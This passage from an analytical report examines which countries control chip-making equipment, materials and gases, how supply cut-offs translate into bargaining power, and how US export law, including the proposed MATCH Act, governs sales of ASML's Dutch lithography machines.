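Trade figures give only a rough idea of which governments control this equipment. According to ECFR, the Western and allied share of China's imports of chip-making machines fell over the past decade mostly because South Korea, the United States and Taiwan lost ground to Singapore and Malaysia. But American companies build machines in Singapore and Malaysia, so some of those imports probably still come from companies that Washington can regulate. Western and allied suppliers still sold China $38 billion of machines in 2024, a large part of their business,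 so an embargo would be expensive for them.

ASM International is one of two Dutch companies besides ASML with a strong position in chip equipment. It has more than half of the market for atomic layer deposition, which builds a film one layer of atoms at a time. The newest transistors need such films because their parts are too small and oddly shaped for older methods to coat evenly. But Tokyo Electron and the American companies sell competing machines, so ASM is close to a chokepoint for some process steps but not for the method as a whole. Losing its machines would delay new factories more than existing ones.

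BESI leads in hybrid bonding, which joins two chips copper to copper, without the tiny balls of solder that older methods use. AMD's accelerators already depend on the technique, but Nvidia's Blackwell and the current generation of HBM do not. BESI may become a chokepoint if memory makers adopt hybrid bonding for taller stacks, but Asian competitors are developing their own machines. Applied Materials, which works with BESI on the technology, bought 9% of the company in 2025 and became its largest shareholder.

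Zeiss supplies its EUV optics only to ASML, so its monopoly would give the German government a say over the same exports, not a separate threat. At imec, a research centre in Leuven, Belgium, chipmakers and equipment companies test new processes years before using them in production. If imec excluded American companies, their next generations of chips might be delayed, but no factory would stop. The companies could also move their engineers and money to another research centre, so imec is more useful to Europe as a way to influence the industry's plans than as something to withhold.

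### Photoresist, wafers and packaging film

Japan's strongest position is in materials. A few Japanese companies, including JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo and Shin-Etsu, make nearly all the photoresist for EUV. Another, Ajinomoto, makes nearly all the insulating film used in the base that connects a large processor to its circuit board. A competitor can analyse both materials, but making them extremely pure and persuading chipmakers to test them would probably take one to three years.

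In 2019, during a dispute with South Korea over wartime forced labour, Japan began requiring individual licences to export photoresist and two other chemicals there. South Korean factories kept running, reportedly in part on resist from a Belgian plant that JSR owned jointly with imec. The restrictions encouraged Japan's best customers to look for other suppliers, and the South Korean government paid companies to develop local substitutes. Japan lifted the restrictions in 2023.

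Merck KGaA, a German company separate from the American drug maker Merck & Co., supplies chipmakers with many specialised chemicals, such as polishing fluids and ingredients for thin films. Chipmakers would have trouble replacing some of these quickly, but they can buy most types from other companies. Merck also makes many of these chemicals in the United States and Asia, where a German export ban might not apply. It has a strong market share, and a few of its products may be small chokepoints, though outsiders can't easily tell which.

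Five companies supply 90% of silicon wafers, according to Akimitsu. One of them, Siltronic in Munich, is smaller than the Japanese leaders, Shin-Etsu and SUMCO. If Siltronic stopped selling to a chipmaker, the others could replace its wafers fairly soon unless their factories were full. The German government evidently thinks the company matters, since it let a Taiwanese takeover fail in 2022 by not approving it in time.

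Soitec, in France, comes closer to controlling its own market, which is for wafers with a thin layer of insulation beneath the surface. Phone makers need these wafers for radio chips, and some optical links in data centres use them, but the logic dies in AI accelerators don't. A French ban on Soitec's exports could therefore disrupt the phone industry, but would do much less harm to frontier labs.

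### Helium after the loss of Qatar

At the start of March 2026, Iranian strikes halted production at Ras Laffan, the Qatari gas complex that supplied about a third of the world's helium. The closure of the Strait of Hormuz also blocked exports. Chip factories use helium to cool wafers, find leaks in vacuum chambers and carry reactive gases into machines, as Tom's Hardware's *The global helium shortage is a direct threat* explains. The president of the American chipmaker Polar told CBS News, in *Helium is way more important than you might think*, that 40% to 50% of the machines in a factory use it. No other gas can replace it at a reasonable price.

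East Asia was badly exposed to Qatar's helium shutdown. South Korea bought 64.7% of its helium from Qatar in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Qatar helium shutdown puts chip supply chain on a two-week clock*. *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (Hsiao, 2026) puts Qatar's share of Taiwan's rare-gas imports at nearly 88%, up from 46% four years earlier. The reports from March warned that stocks might run out within weeks.

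Yet in Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026), a chemist interviewed in November had not heard of any chip plant shutting down. This is partly because the rest of the world produces more than enough helium for chipmaking. Qatar produced 63 million of the world's 190 million cubic metres in 2025. The other 127 million is more than three times what the chip industry uses, which is about a fifth of the world total, or 38 million. The price tripled, but helium is a small part of the cost of a chip, so chipmakers could afford to outbid other users. A University of Chicago laboratory that needs helium for drug research was offered half of its previous year's supply and had to decide which instruments to give up.

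Chipmakers were partly affected, as one of Polar's three helium suppliers rationed its deliveries. Large stocks are also difficult to keep, because a transport container holds liquid helium for only about 45 days before it boils off, according to Báo Hà Tĩnh's *Khủng hoảng heli bủa vây ngành chip và bán dẫn* ("Helium crisis besets the chip industry"). Some suppliers store the gas in underground salt caverns, but the US government sold its own reserve in 2024.

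The United States gained from the disruption. Its helium exports rose by 70%, and by July it had become the leading source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan (Wang, 2026, *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*). China restricted its exports on 10 July, which Hsiao (2026, *China's temporary helium export ban*) took as a sign that Beijing expected the problem to last. Asian chipmakers therefore replaced a supplier in a war zone with the United States, which has often used trade restrictions and might oppose Europe in a dispute over AI.

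Recovery depends more on shipping than on repairs. Damage will keep 17% of Qatar's gas-liquefaction capacity out of use for three to five years, according to EnterpriseAM's *QatarEnergy is lining up new LNG capacity and a dozen empty carriers* (2026). But the head of QatarEnergy said the company could resume normal operations within weeks of the strait reopening.

European companies distribute much of the world's helium but do not control its sources. Báo Hà Tĩnh reports an estimate that Linde, Air Liquide and the American company Air Products handle about two-thirds of distribution. Linde and Air Liquide also supply chip factories with nitrogen and other gases, often from plants next door. Their sudden withdrawal would be very disruptive, but the plants and staff are local, so a host government could take over the operations. Linde is also hard to count as European for this purpose because,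 despite its German origins, it merged with the American company Praxair in 2018, has its legal seat in Ireland and lists its shares only in the United States. Air Liquide is French, but it has more of a strong market position than a chokepoint.

### Gallium, germanium and rare earths

China has deliberately used its control of minerals. In 2010 it restricted rare earth exports to Japan after the Japanese coastguard seized a Chinese trawler. In August 2023 it began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium, and in December 2024 it banned exports of both to the United States. The price of gallium outside China rose sharply. The ban threatened the equipment around AI accelerators more than their logic dies, which are made of silicon. Gallium is used in power electronics and in the lasers that carry data between servers, and germanium is used in optical fibre.

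China makes about 99% of the world's primary gallium, although other countries have it too. Gallium occurs in bauxite, the ore of aluminium, and refineries can extract it while processing the ore into alumina. Akimitsu notes that Western companies refine about a third of the world's alumina but recover almost none of the gallium. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan used to produce gallium but stopped when cheaper Chinese material arrived. Akimitsu also cites an estimate that existing bauxite and zinc processing could yield five times current production.

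Adding gallium recovery equipment to a refinery would take perhaps two to four years. Companies have announced projects in Greece and several other countries since 2023, but these projects need protection, for example a guaranteed buyer, in case China lowers its gallium price again. Stockpiling is another option because quantities are so small. The world produced only 909 tonnes in 2025.

Rare earths are much harder to replace. China mines 69% of them and processes 90%. A new mine can take a decade to go from discovery to production, and building one at a known deposit can take four to five years. Magnets without rare earths are about a tenth as strong. The motors that position wafers in ASML's machines use rare-earth magnets, so China could respond to a Dutch export ban by restricting supply, which would make new machines harder to build.

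In October 2025 China announced that foreign companies would need its permission to export certain goods containing even small amounts of Chinese rare earths. It planned to review applications involving the most advanced chips case by case. After Presidents Trump and Xi met at the end of the month, China suspended the new rules for a year, and the United States suspended a rule that extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. China's earlier licence requirements for several rare earths remained in place.

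### Steps, replacement times and European positions

The times in the table are rough estimates of how long other suppliers would need to replace most of what the leading country sells, if they had enough money and started at once. Customers would suffer long before then where stocks are low, but could manage for longer where existing machines keep running.

| Step | Controlling countries | Replacement time | European position |
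|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | Netherlands, with German optics | Well over 5 years | Chokepoint (ASML, Zeiss) |
| Leading-edge manufacture | Taiwan; then South Korea, US | 5 years or more | None |
| Advanced packaging | Taiwan | 2–3 years | Almost none |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea; then US | 3–5 years | None |
| Deposition, etching and inspection machines | US, Japan | 3–5 years | Strong share, near-chokepoint in some steps (ASM International) |
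| Hybrid-bonding machines | Netherlands | 1–3 years | Possible future chokepoint (BESI) |
| EUV photoresist | Japan | 1–3 years | Small production in Belgium |
| Silicon wafers | Japan; then Taiwan, Germany, South Korea | 2–4 years | Market share (Siltronic); near-chokepoint in insulated wafers (Soitec) |
| Packaging film | Japan | 1–3 years | None |
| Process chemicals | Japan, US, Germany | Months to 2 years | Strong share (Merck KGaA) |
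| Helium | US, Qatar | Months for Qatar's share, years for America's | Distribution (Air Liquide, partly Linde) |
| Gallium and germanium | China | 2–4 years | Little production, new projects |
| Rare earths | China | 5–10 years | Very little processing |

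## When control of a supply gives bargaining power

Being hard to replace does not by itself give a supplier bargaining power. China made the Dutch government back down within one autumn by banning exports of the chips that Nexperia packages there. ASML's EUV machines are far harder to replace than that packaging, but the Netherlands has gained nothing comparable from ASML's monopoly on them.

### Three conditions for leverage

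Dylan interviewed former Dutch and American officials about the talks over ASML's sales to China, and concluded that a middle power has leverage over a leading power only if it meets three conditions:

1. It controls something that the leading power cannot easily replace.
2. Losing the supply would cost the leading power more than it would cost the middle power.
3. It can withstand escalation by the leading power, at least for as long as the dispute requires.

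Escalation can be vertical, meaning harsher measures in the same field, such as withholding the American parts in ASML's machines. It can also be horizontal, meaning measures in other fields, such as finance or defence. Dylan has no doubt that ASML is hard to replace, but thinks the Netherlands would struggle to use this as leverage, because stopping EUV deliveries would wreck ASML's business and the United States could then retaliate in other fields. None of the former American officials interviewed mentioned fear of Dutch retaliation as a reason for holding back.

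In the Nexperia dispute, China met all three conditions for the short time it needed to. Carmakers could not arrange other packaging before they ran out of chips, China gave up only the income from packaging some ordinary components, and the Dutch government did not escalate. So a supplier that buyers could replace within a year may have more leverage than one they could not replace within five, if their stocks of the first supplier's product would last only weeks.

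Dylan's list leaves out the size of the demand. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2025), in *Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics*, point out that a government will give in only if complying would hurt it less than the punishment. The damage a supplier can threaten therefore limits how much it can demand. In ordinary times, Washington would give up little by promising not to cut off European customers. But it might believe that making American labs train their models more slowly would lose it the race with China. The same chokepoint could therefore be strong enough to obtain the promise but far too weak to slow the labs.

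### What it costs to lose a supplier

Economists can put rough numbers on the damage with a standard model of demand. It assumes a constant elasticity of substitution, written σ. If one supplier's price rises by 1% relative to another's, buyers shift the ratio of the quantities they buy from the two by σ%, so a high σ means that the products are close substitutes. When the buyer chooses the best mix, the cost of one useful unit of the input is

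P = (a₁p₁^(1−σ) + a₂p₂^(1−σ) + …)^(1/(1−σ))

where each p is a supplier's price and each a reflects how useful its product is. Each supplier's part of the sum in brackets equals its share of the buyer's spending. If suppliers with a combined share s refuse to sell, the sum shrinks to (1 − s) of its former size, and for σ above 1 the buyer's cost rises by

(1 − s)^(−1/(σ−1)) − 1

*A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) builds its measure of power on this, setting σ at 6 for ordinary goods and 1.78 for financial services. The table uses similar values, 5 and 2.

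| Share of supply withheld | Cost increase at σ = 5 | Cost increase at σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 14% | 67% |
| 50% | 19% | 100% |
| 85% | 61% | 567% |
| 90% | 78% | 900% |
| 95% | 111% | 1,900% |

At σ = 5, a supplier with half the market can raise the buyer's costs by about 19% by refusing to sell, and one with 40% can raise them by about 14%. If both refuse, costs rise by about 78%, more than twice the sum of the separate increases, because the buyer can no longer replace one with the other and has to rely on companies that previously had a tenth of the market.

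A supplier with a 40% share could therefore inflict only 14% damage alone, but it adds about 59 percentage points to the damage if it joins a supplier already refusing to sell. This gives it good reason to join, but also to ask for a lot, either from its partner for joining or from the buyer for staying out.

The formula also explains why a small rival matters so much. *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) stresses the difference between controlling 95% and 85% of an input, which in the table nearly halves the damage at σ = 5. Chip-making equipment offers a rough example. By ECFR's count, the Western and allied share of China's imports fell from 89% to 81% in a decade, which at σ = 5 cut the cost increase those suppliers could jointly impose from 74% to 51%. (The calculation treats all chip-making machines as partial substitutes for one another,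 which understates the importance of the few that have none.)

The same reasoning applies to Europe as a buyer of AI. In *The Great Game* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026), a model of competition between two great powers, a country that can turn to one of them has less to fear from the other. Good Chinese open-weight models therefore reduce Washington's leverage over Europe, even if Europeans seldom use them.

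Joint control gives more leverage than the suppliers' individual leverage added together only when they sell substitutes, as ASML and Nikon do in immersion lithography. EUV machines and high-bandwidth memory are complements, because an accelerator needs both. In the model, if σ is 1 or less, losing either input stops production, so a second refusal does no further damage. A Dutch and South Korean partnership might still help the two countries share the losses from retaliation, but the 78% in the example does not apply to it.

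The formula's result depends on which products the analyst counts as substitutes. ASML has 100% of the EUV market, so if only EUV machines count, the formula gives an infinite cost increase. At Patel's prices, EUV machines make up at most 2.4% of the cost of an AI data centre, and an analyst who treated everything in the data centre as substitutable would find that losing the machines raised costs by 0.6%. Neither figure is useful, because the first is too high given that chipmakers have partial workarounds, and the second is too low given that nothing else in a data centre can do the machines' work.

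### Time, stocks and retaliation

The formula compares the buyer's situation before the cut-off with its situation after it has rearranged its purchases as well as it can. Clayton and colleagues say their estimates are for the medium run, and they leave the time needed to build new capacity to future research. For EUV machines, the formula therefore exaggerates the damage in the early months, since the first cancelled delivery would take about a year to affect the supply of accelerators. A European government would have to withstand American pressure for that long before the American labs felt a shortage. For memory chips, the formula understates the early damage, because buyers use the chips up continuously and the other manufacturers have no spare capacity.

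The formula also holds the remaining suppliers' prices constant. That is reasonable for a small country that has lost a supplier, because its extra orders hardly affect the world market. If American labs and their chipmakers all needed a substitute at once, the remaining suppliers would raise their prices or run out.

The formula also leaves out retaliation by the buyer. Liu and Yang (2024), in *International Power*, add retaliation to a trade model and find that the bargaining outcome depends on how unequally the two sides depend on each other. They also argue that a cut-off generally hurts the buyer more than the seller, because the buyer loses the input while the seller loses only the profit on the sale. ASML's position fits this description in lithography alone. But Europe also rents its frontier models and most of its cloud computing from American companies, so its position across all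 trade looks much worse.

In most geoeconomic models, Europe cannot make threats of its own. Clayton and colleagues, for example, assume in their estimates that only the United States and China can cut off exports. They place the whole euro area in an American coalition with Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, so ASML's machines count towards American power. The estimates therefore do not measure how much power the Netherlands would have on its own.

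### Why a damaging threat can fail

A threat also has to be believable. Suppose Europe demands guaranteed access to frontier models and threatens to stop EUV deliveries if the United States refuses. If the United States does refuse, Europe can back down or stop deliveries. If Europe stops deliveries, the United States can give in or retaliate. The table gives invented gains and losses for each outcome, compared with Europe making no demand.

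| Outcome | Europe | United States |
|---|---|---|
| The United States accepts the demand | +10 | −10 |
| It refuses, and Europe backs down | −2 | 0 |
| It refuses, Europe stops deliveries, and it gives in | +5 | −20 |
| It refuses, Europe stops deliveries, and it retaliates | −40 | −15 |

If Europe stops deliveries, the United States loses less by retaliating (15) than by giving in (20), so it would retaliate. Europe expects this, so if the United States refused its demand, Europe would back down and lose 2 rather than stop deliveries and lose 40. The United States expects Europe to back down, so it would refuse. Europe therefore does best to make no demand.

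Even though a stoppage would hurt the United States more than meeting the demand would, the threat fails because both sides know that carrying it out would be irrational for Europe. In game theory, a set of plans is subgame perfect if each side would still want to follow its plan at every point the game could reach. Clayton and colleagues warn that economic threats often fail this test because carrying them out usually hurts both sides.

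Now suppose that retaliating would cost the United States 25 instead of 15, perhaps because Europe could respond with measures against American cloud companies. The United States would then prefer to give in once deliveries had stopped. Europe would be willing to stop them, and the United States, knowing this, would accept the demand at the start, so Europe would not have to withhold any machines. ASML is equally hard to replace in both versions, and the outcome changes only because retaliation costs the United States more.

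Neither version ends with a cut-off, because both sides know all the numbers. Real governments have to guess at one another's losses and resolve, and cut-offs can happen when they guess wrong. An outside observer can learn little from the absence of a cut-off, since a threat may have succeeded quietly or never have worried anyone. Dylan's interviews are therefore valuable, because they record what people on the other side said they had feared.

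A government that deals with many countries has a reason to carry out a threat even at a loss, because the others are watching, and this makes its threats more believable. This helps the United States and China more than the Netherlands, which has one major chokepoint and would rarely get a second chance to show its resolve. Great powers can also make several threats at once. Clayton and colleagues give the example of China's Belt and Road Initiative, in which a borrower that defaults on a loan also risks losing infrastructure projects and access to Chinese goods.

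Europe could credibly threaten to tax exports of EUV machines, since the tax would bring in revenue. But Washington would have little reason to make concessions, because the machines are such a small part of a data centre's cost that American companies would pay the tax and carry on.

An offer avoids some of these problems. If Europe offered a benefit in exchange for access and withdrew it after a refusal, the United States would be no worse off than before and would have less reason to retaliate. Clayton and colleagues also find that offers give the other side less reason to develop alternatives than threats do. But the benefit has to be something the United States does not already have, and ASML already sells nearly every EUV machine it can build to the chipmakers in America's supply chain. Earlier delivery to favoured customers would have some value while machines are scarce, but it would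 make other customers wait longer.

### Losing a chokepoint by using it

guywj, in *The Limits of Leverage*, compares a chokepoint to a bee's sting, which the bee loses by using it. A buyer that has been cut off, or fears that it will be, starts looking for substitutes. ASML also keeps its technical lead partly by working closely with its best customers, so losing one could slow its progress. In the longer run, founders may avoid a country whose government turns successful companies into weapons. The essay supports the aim of building European leverage, but argues that these costs make a threat less believable in the first place.

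There is good evidence that buyers respond this way. Clayton and colleagues used language models to analyse companies' earnings calls and analysts' reports, and found that Chinese firms responded to American chip controls by spending more on domestic research. After Western governments imposed sanctions over Crimea in 2014, Russia began developing its own payment system and connecting to Chinese ones. This partly explains why the much heavier sanctions of 2022 had a muted effect. Japan's restrictions on photoresist pushed South Korea to develop its own suppliers. Drezner argues in *Network and Structural Power* that the United States is already weakening its position by using economic pressure against allies.

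But losing a chokepoint can take a long time. China has been unable to buy EUV machines since 2019, and after seven years of trying, there is no public evidence that it can mass-produce chips with EUV machines of its own. The comparison with a sting suits photoresist better than EUV. A government that badly needed access to frontier models over the next three years might reasonably accept losing a monopoly in ten years.

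The United States would probably catch up with ASML faster than China has, since ASML's light sources already come from San Diego. An American rival could weaken Europe's leverage without matching ASML. If it could supply 10% of the market, the cost increase from an ASML boycott would fall from infinite to 78%, assuming an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 5. A Chinese machine of the same quality would weaken Europe's leverage over the United States much less, because the US government would be unlikely to let American chipmakers depend on it.

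Europe may lose some of its leverage even if it never cuts off supply. In the model of Clayton and colleagues, countries change what they produce as soon as they expect threats. European politicians and researchers openly discuss ASML as a bargaining chip, and the former British prime minister Rishi Sunak has recommended an "ASML strategy" of occupying chokepoints. Such talk gives American officials a reason to fund a second supplier, whatever the Dutch government intends.

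### Being indispensable without making threats

Bruegel argues that Europe can benefit from being indispensable without refusing to sell anything. Other powers may need European cooperation for their own policies. They may refrain from using their chokepoints against Europe because Europe could respond with its own. They also gain a commercial interest in keeping Europe stable and well supplied.

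The deterrence argument has the same problem as the game above, since a response that would ruin Europe deters nobody. And the more seriously other governments take the threat, the more reason they have to find other suppliers. A partial solution is to limit the threat. Clayton and colleagues find that a dominant power can gain by binding itself to modest demands, because other countries then have less reason to leave its network. By the same logic, Europe could promise to withhold machines only if someone first cut off its access to AI. Washington could then protect its supply of machines by not ordering a cutoff, so an American replacement for ASML would be harder to justify.

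Liu and Yang provide some evidence that trade dependence has effects without having to pass a threshold. They measured how much each country relied on every other country's exports over 20 years and compared this with a database of 19 million diplomatic and political events. When the dependence between two countries became more unequal, they dealt and negotiated with each other more. This doesn't show that either country got better terms, and the database includes military threats as well as requests for talks.

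The American order of June 2026 shows the risk of relying on shared commercial interests. Dutch customers got no exemption, despite ASML's monopoly. This was a single, short-lived order, so it does not prove that indispensability never deters. A chokepoint can deter a decision only if decision-makers consider it in time, and officials who worried about the supply of chips may have had no chance to object because other agencies did not review the order.

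Bruegel's best example of influence is that American controls on lithography exports to China work only if the Netherlands cooperates. This gives the Dutch bargaining power as long as the United States cannot impose the same controls on its own.

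## How the United States controls the export of Dutch machines

The United States can impose lithography controls on its own and has done so once, in October 2023, when it began requiring American licences for two Dutch machines that the Dutch government still let ASML sell to China. The Netherlands took back control of those licences a year later, but only by adopting the American restrictions itself. In early December 2026 Congress was close to passing the MATCH Act, which would set the Netherlands a deadline for restricting most of the machines that ASML can still sell to China.

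### American parts and technology in a Dutch machine

A country's export controls usually apply to goods leaving that country. American controls also apply to some goods made abroad, and ASML's machines can fall under them in several ways.

One way a Dutch machine can come under American jurisdiction is by containing American parts. American law normally disregards small amounts of American content in a foreign product, and for exports to China the threshold is usually 25%. The exporter adds up the value of the American parts that would themselves need a licence for China and divides it by the product's price. If a machine costs €80 million and contains €16 million of such parts, the share is 20%, and the seller needs no American licence. According to amuse on X's *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, an EUV machine that a Chinese customer ordered during President Trump's first term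 fell below the threshold, so Washington had to persuade the Dutch government to stop the sale. If the threshold is 0%, a single controlled part of any value brings the whole machine under American jurisdiction.

The Foreign Direct Product Rule (FDPR) can apply even to a machine without American parts. It extends American controls to goods that a foreign company makes with certain American technology or software, or in a factory whose main equipment was made with such technology. In 2020 the Trump administration used the rule to stop foreign foundries from making chips for the Chinese company Huawei. Newer versions also cover machines that contain a chip made with American technology. Since nearly every chip factory uses some American equipment or design software, these versions cover almost any modern machine with a computer in it.

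The US government can also put conditions on the export of American parts. ASML's EUV light sources come from San Diego, and the government could allow their export to the Netherlands only if the finished machines stay out of certain Chinese factories. The House version of the MATCH Act (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170*, 2026) lists this method among those the Commerce Department may use. ASML could dispute American jurisdiction over a Dutch machine, but it could not finish an EUV machine without the light source.

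ASML's EUV machines have American ties besides the light source and the Connecticut-made mask stage. Dylan adds that ASML builds them under a licence from the US Department of Energy, and that an ASML subsidiary in San José makes the tools that find defects in EUV-printed wafers. ASML could in principle replace American parts with European or Japanese ones, and some American officials worried that heavy use of the foreign direct product rule (FDPR) would drive foreign companies to do so. For EUV, this would require developing a new light source and would probably take many years.

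These powers let Washington forbid a sale but not compel one, so American export law could not overturn a European government's order that ASML stop delivering EUV machines to Taiwan. Washington could retaliate by withholding the American parts, but that would stop ASML from making EUV machines for anyone, including the chipmakers that supply American labs. Tariffs or financial measures would probably serve the United States better.

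### What a company risks by disobeying

The United States can punish ASML even though American officials have no authority to enter its headquarters in Veldhoven. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, a deliberate violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million, and up to 20 years in prison for the individuals responsible. The Commerce Department can also impose a civil fine of twice the value of the transaction, or €160 million for an €80 million machine. The worst penalty for ASML would be a ban on receiving American goods and technology, which the department can also impose. The threat of a ban is effective even if nobody carries it out, because ASML would lose its light sources and much of its ability to serve American customers.

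The controls can also apply to repairs. An American regulation called General Prohibition Ten forbids anyone to service, finance or otherwise deal with an item they know has been, or is about to be, part of an export violation. The House text suggests using this prohibition to require licences for maintenance. It would also have the Commerce Department write to the heads of foreign toolmakers about the new controls and the penalties.

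A company that obeys American export controls may be penalized in China. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that China adopted decrees that year threatening heavy penalties for foreign companies that break contracts to comply with another country's sanctions. ASML has contracts to maintain machines in China, so an American order to stop could make it impossible for ASML to obey both countries' laws.

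### From EUV to older machines, 2018 to 2024

The Dutch government approved a licence to export EUV machines to China in 2018. American defence officials met their Dutch counterparts at the Dutch embassy in Washington late that year and again in January 2019, according to van der Lugt. Mike Pompeo, the secretary of state, also raised the matter with Prime Minister Mark Rutte, and American officials showed the Dutch an intelligence assessment. The Netherlands let the licence lapse in mid-2019, before ASML had delivered a machine. Chinese chipmakers turned to DUV machines, which they could still buy.

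In October 2022, the United States restricted exports of 11 types of American chipmaking equipment and asked its allies to do the same. President Biden raised DUV immersion machines with Rutte at the White House in January 2023. Later that month, Jake Sullivan, the American national security adviser, reached an agreement with the Dutch that neither government published. Van der Lugt writes that the Americans had brought their support for Ukraine into the negotiations.

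The Dutch rules followed in June 2023. They required a Dutch licence for DUV machines with a maximum overlay error of 1.50 nanometres or less. Overlay error is the distance by which a machine misplaces a new pattern relative to the one below it. This is a sensible way to single out the machines that matter for AI, because multiple patterning, the substitute for EUV, only works if the exposures line up.

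That still left machines with slightly larger errors, which van der Lugt calls ASML's cash cows because their sales help pay for its research. In October 2023 the United States set the content threshold at 0% for machines with errors between 1.50 and 2.4 nanometres going to factories that made advanced chips. ASML now needed American permission for sales the Dutch rules allowed. A year earlier the Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, had said the Americans could not simply impose such changes.

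In September 2024 the Netherlands introduced its own licence requirement for the same range of machines. The American requirement then stopped applying, and ASML told its shareholders that the Dutch government would handle the licences. The Dutch government had regained authority over these sales by agreeing to use it as the US government wanted.

| ASML machines | Largest alignment error | Licence needed for China |
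|---|---|---|
| EUV | – | Dutch, withheld since 2019 |
| NXT:2000i, 2050i and 2100i | up to 1.50 nm | Dutch, under the rules of June 2023 |
| NXT:1970i and 1980i | over 1.50 and up to 2.4 nm | American from October 2023 for advanced factories; Dutch from September 2024 |
| Less precise immersion machines | over 2.4 nm | Outside these rules; the Senate's MATCH Act would cover them |

In December 2024 the Biden administration extended the FDPR to chipmaking equipment. It exempted exports from the Netherlands and Japan, which had their own controls, so for ASML the rule mainly affected machines shipped from other countries. According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, the Trump administration has made no substantive update since. It has relied on private pressure instead. Techzine's *U.S. concerned about possible ASML EUV leak to China* reports that in 2026 the administration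 urged the Netherlands not to renew licences for DUV machines bound for China.

### What former officials said about Dutch influence

Dylan chose the negotiations of 2022 to 2024 as a test because, if any chokepoint can give a middle power leverage, ASML should. The interviewees were senior former officials who had taken part in the negotiations. The findings appeared as a preview of a forthcoming paper.

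The two governments wanted different things. Most of the interview evidence suggests that the Dutch would not have restricted DUV machines on the same timetable without American pressure. One American said that the Netherlands acted because the United States was forcing it to. The Dutch had a lot to lose, since China accounted for 70% of ASML's sales of DUV immersion machines in 2024, and ASML spent €16 billion that year on suppliers, mostly in the Netherlands and the rest of the EU.

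There is some evidence that the Dutch influenced the outcome. The United States restricted its own companies first, at a particular cost to Lam Research. Alan Estevez, the official in charge of export controls, publicly called this a "down payment" to show that America had something at stake too. Dutch officials had complained that American etching and deposition machines were helping Chinese factories to manage without EUV. (Van der Lugt gives a less flattering account, in which the Americans left etching machines out at first and added them only after Dutch companies objected.)

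ASML also gained time, because the Dutch rules came five months after the January agreement, and in September 2023 the Dutch government licensed it to keep shipping restricted machines until January 2024. ASML reportedly sent 21 DUV machines to China in October and 16 in November. China's share of ASML's sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 29% in 2023. Even the American rule of October 2023 helped the Dutch government, because Dutch officials could tell China that the United States was coercing them.

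Dylan then finds that most of these apparent successes were smaller than they looked. The Americans would not have restricted their own companies unless they expected it to slow Chinese chipmaking. The gap between the deal and the rules was not a Dutch victory, because the two governments had agreed the timetable in advance. When American officials learned how many machines ASML was shipping, the US commerce secretary confronted ASML's chief executive, and the Dutch government revoked licences for the NXT:2050i and 2100i in January 2024. The Dutch government and ASML were also sometimes at odds. The volume of sales surprised the government, and an American official recalled that ASML's chief executive had tried to shift the blame onto the government.

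The American officials said they could have used the FDPR from the start, and several regretted not moving faster. They said they had held back mainly because they valued voluntary cooperation among allies, which the Biden administration had committed to. Some also mentioned the risk that foreign companies would redesign their products to avoid American parts, but none mentioned fear of Dutch retaliation.

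This is the best direct evidence on whether ASML gives the Dutch leverage, but the method has limits. Former officials were recalling negotiations whose outcome they knew, and Americans may be reluctant to admit fearing a small ally. Dylan records which reasons each person mentioned at least once, which is a poor guide to how much each reason affected a decision. Because the Netherlands never threatened to withhold EUV machines, the interviews can't show how the Americans would have responded if it had. The dispute was also about one company's sales to a third country, and a Dutch government that would not risk a trade war over those sales might still risk one if Washington had cut Dutch hospitals and banks off from every American model.

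The reasons the officials gave are also less reassuring for the Netherlands than they would have been in 2024. The Biden administration gave the Dutch some consideration because it cared about alliances, but control of ASML does nothing to make another administration make the same choice.

### What the MATCH Act would require

Congress took up the matter partly because the Trump administration had not tightened the rules. Representative Michael Baumgartner introduced the House version of the MATCH Act (Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware) on 2 April 2026, and a bipartisan group of senators led by Pete Ricketts introduced the Senate version on 13 April. Under both versions, American officials would list the most important machines and factories, then negotiate with the countries that make the machines, chiefly the Netherlands and Japan. If an ally had not adopted equivalent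 controls by a deadline, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to that country's exports.

The U.S. Senate's version of the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) differs from the House committee's on several points that matter to the Dutch.

| | Senate bill, April 2026 | House committee text, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for allies | 150 days | 240 days |
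| One possible extension | up to 90 days | up to 60 days |
| When American controls follow | Officials certify that the ally has not acted, that diplomacy has failed and that delay would harm national security | Officials cannot certify that every ally has equivalent controls |
| Licence applications | Policy of denial | Presumption of denial |
| Expiry | None | After five years |

The Senate's deadline is shorter, but an administration that wanted to spare the Netherlands could avoid acting by declining to certify that diplomacy had failed. The House text does not allow this, and it also forbids the government from using the extension to accept weaker allied rules.

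The Senate bill covers every DUV immersion machine and names Huawei, the foundries SMIC and Hua Hong, and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC. Both versions exempt existing factories in China owned by foreign companies, such as the South Korean memory makers. They count remote diagnosis, software updates, staff training and advice on adjusting a process as servicing, so ASML could not get round a ban by helping its customers remotely.

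The sponsors' best chance of passing the act is to attach it to the defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. Three Republican committee chairmen in the House called for this on 12 November (Zhang, *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*, 2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, became the last of the congressional leaders to agree (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told Marketplace that Trump would have to sign almost anything in the defence bill because he wants its money for the military and the war in Iran (*The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*, 2026).

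Negotiators softened one provision. Eastland reports that toolmakers will need American permission to service restricted machines in China but will not face an outright ban. How much this helps ASML depends on how many applications Washington approves. The deadline apparently came from the House. Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* says allies would have eight months, or about 240 days, to comply.

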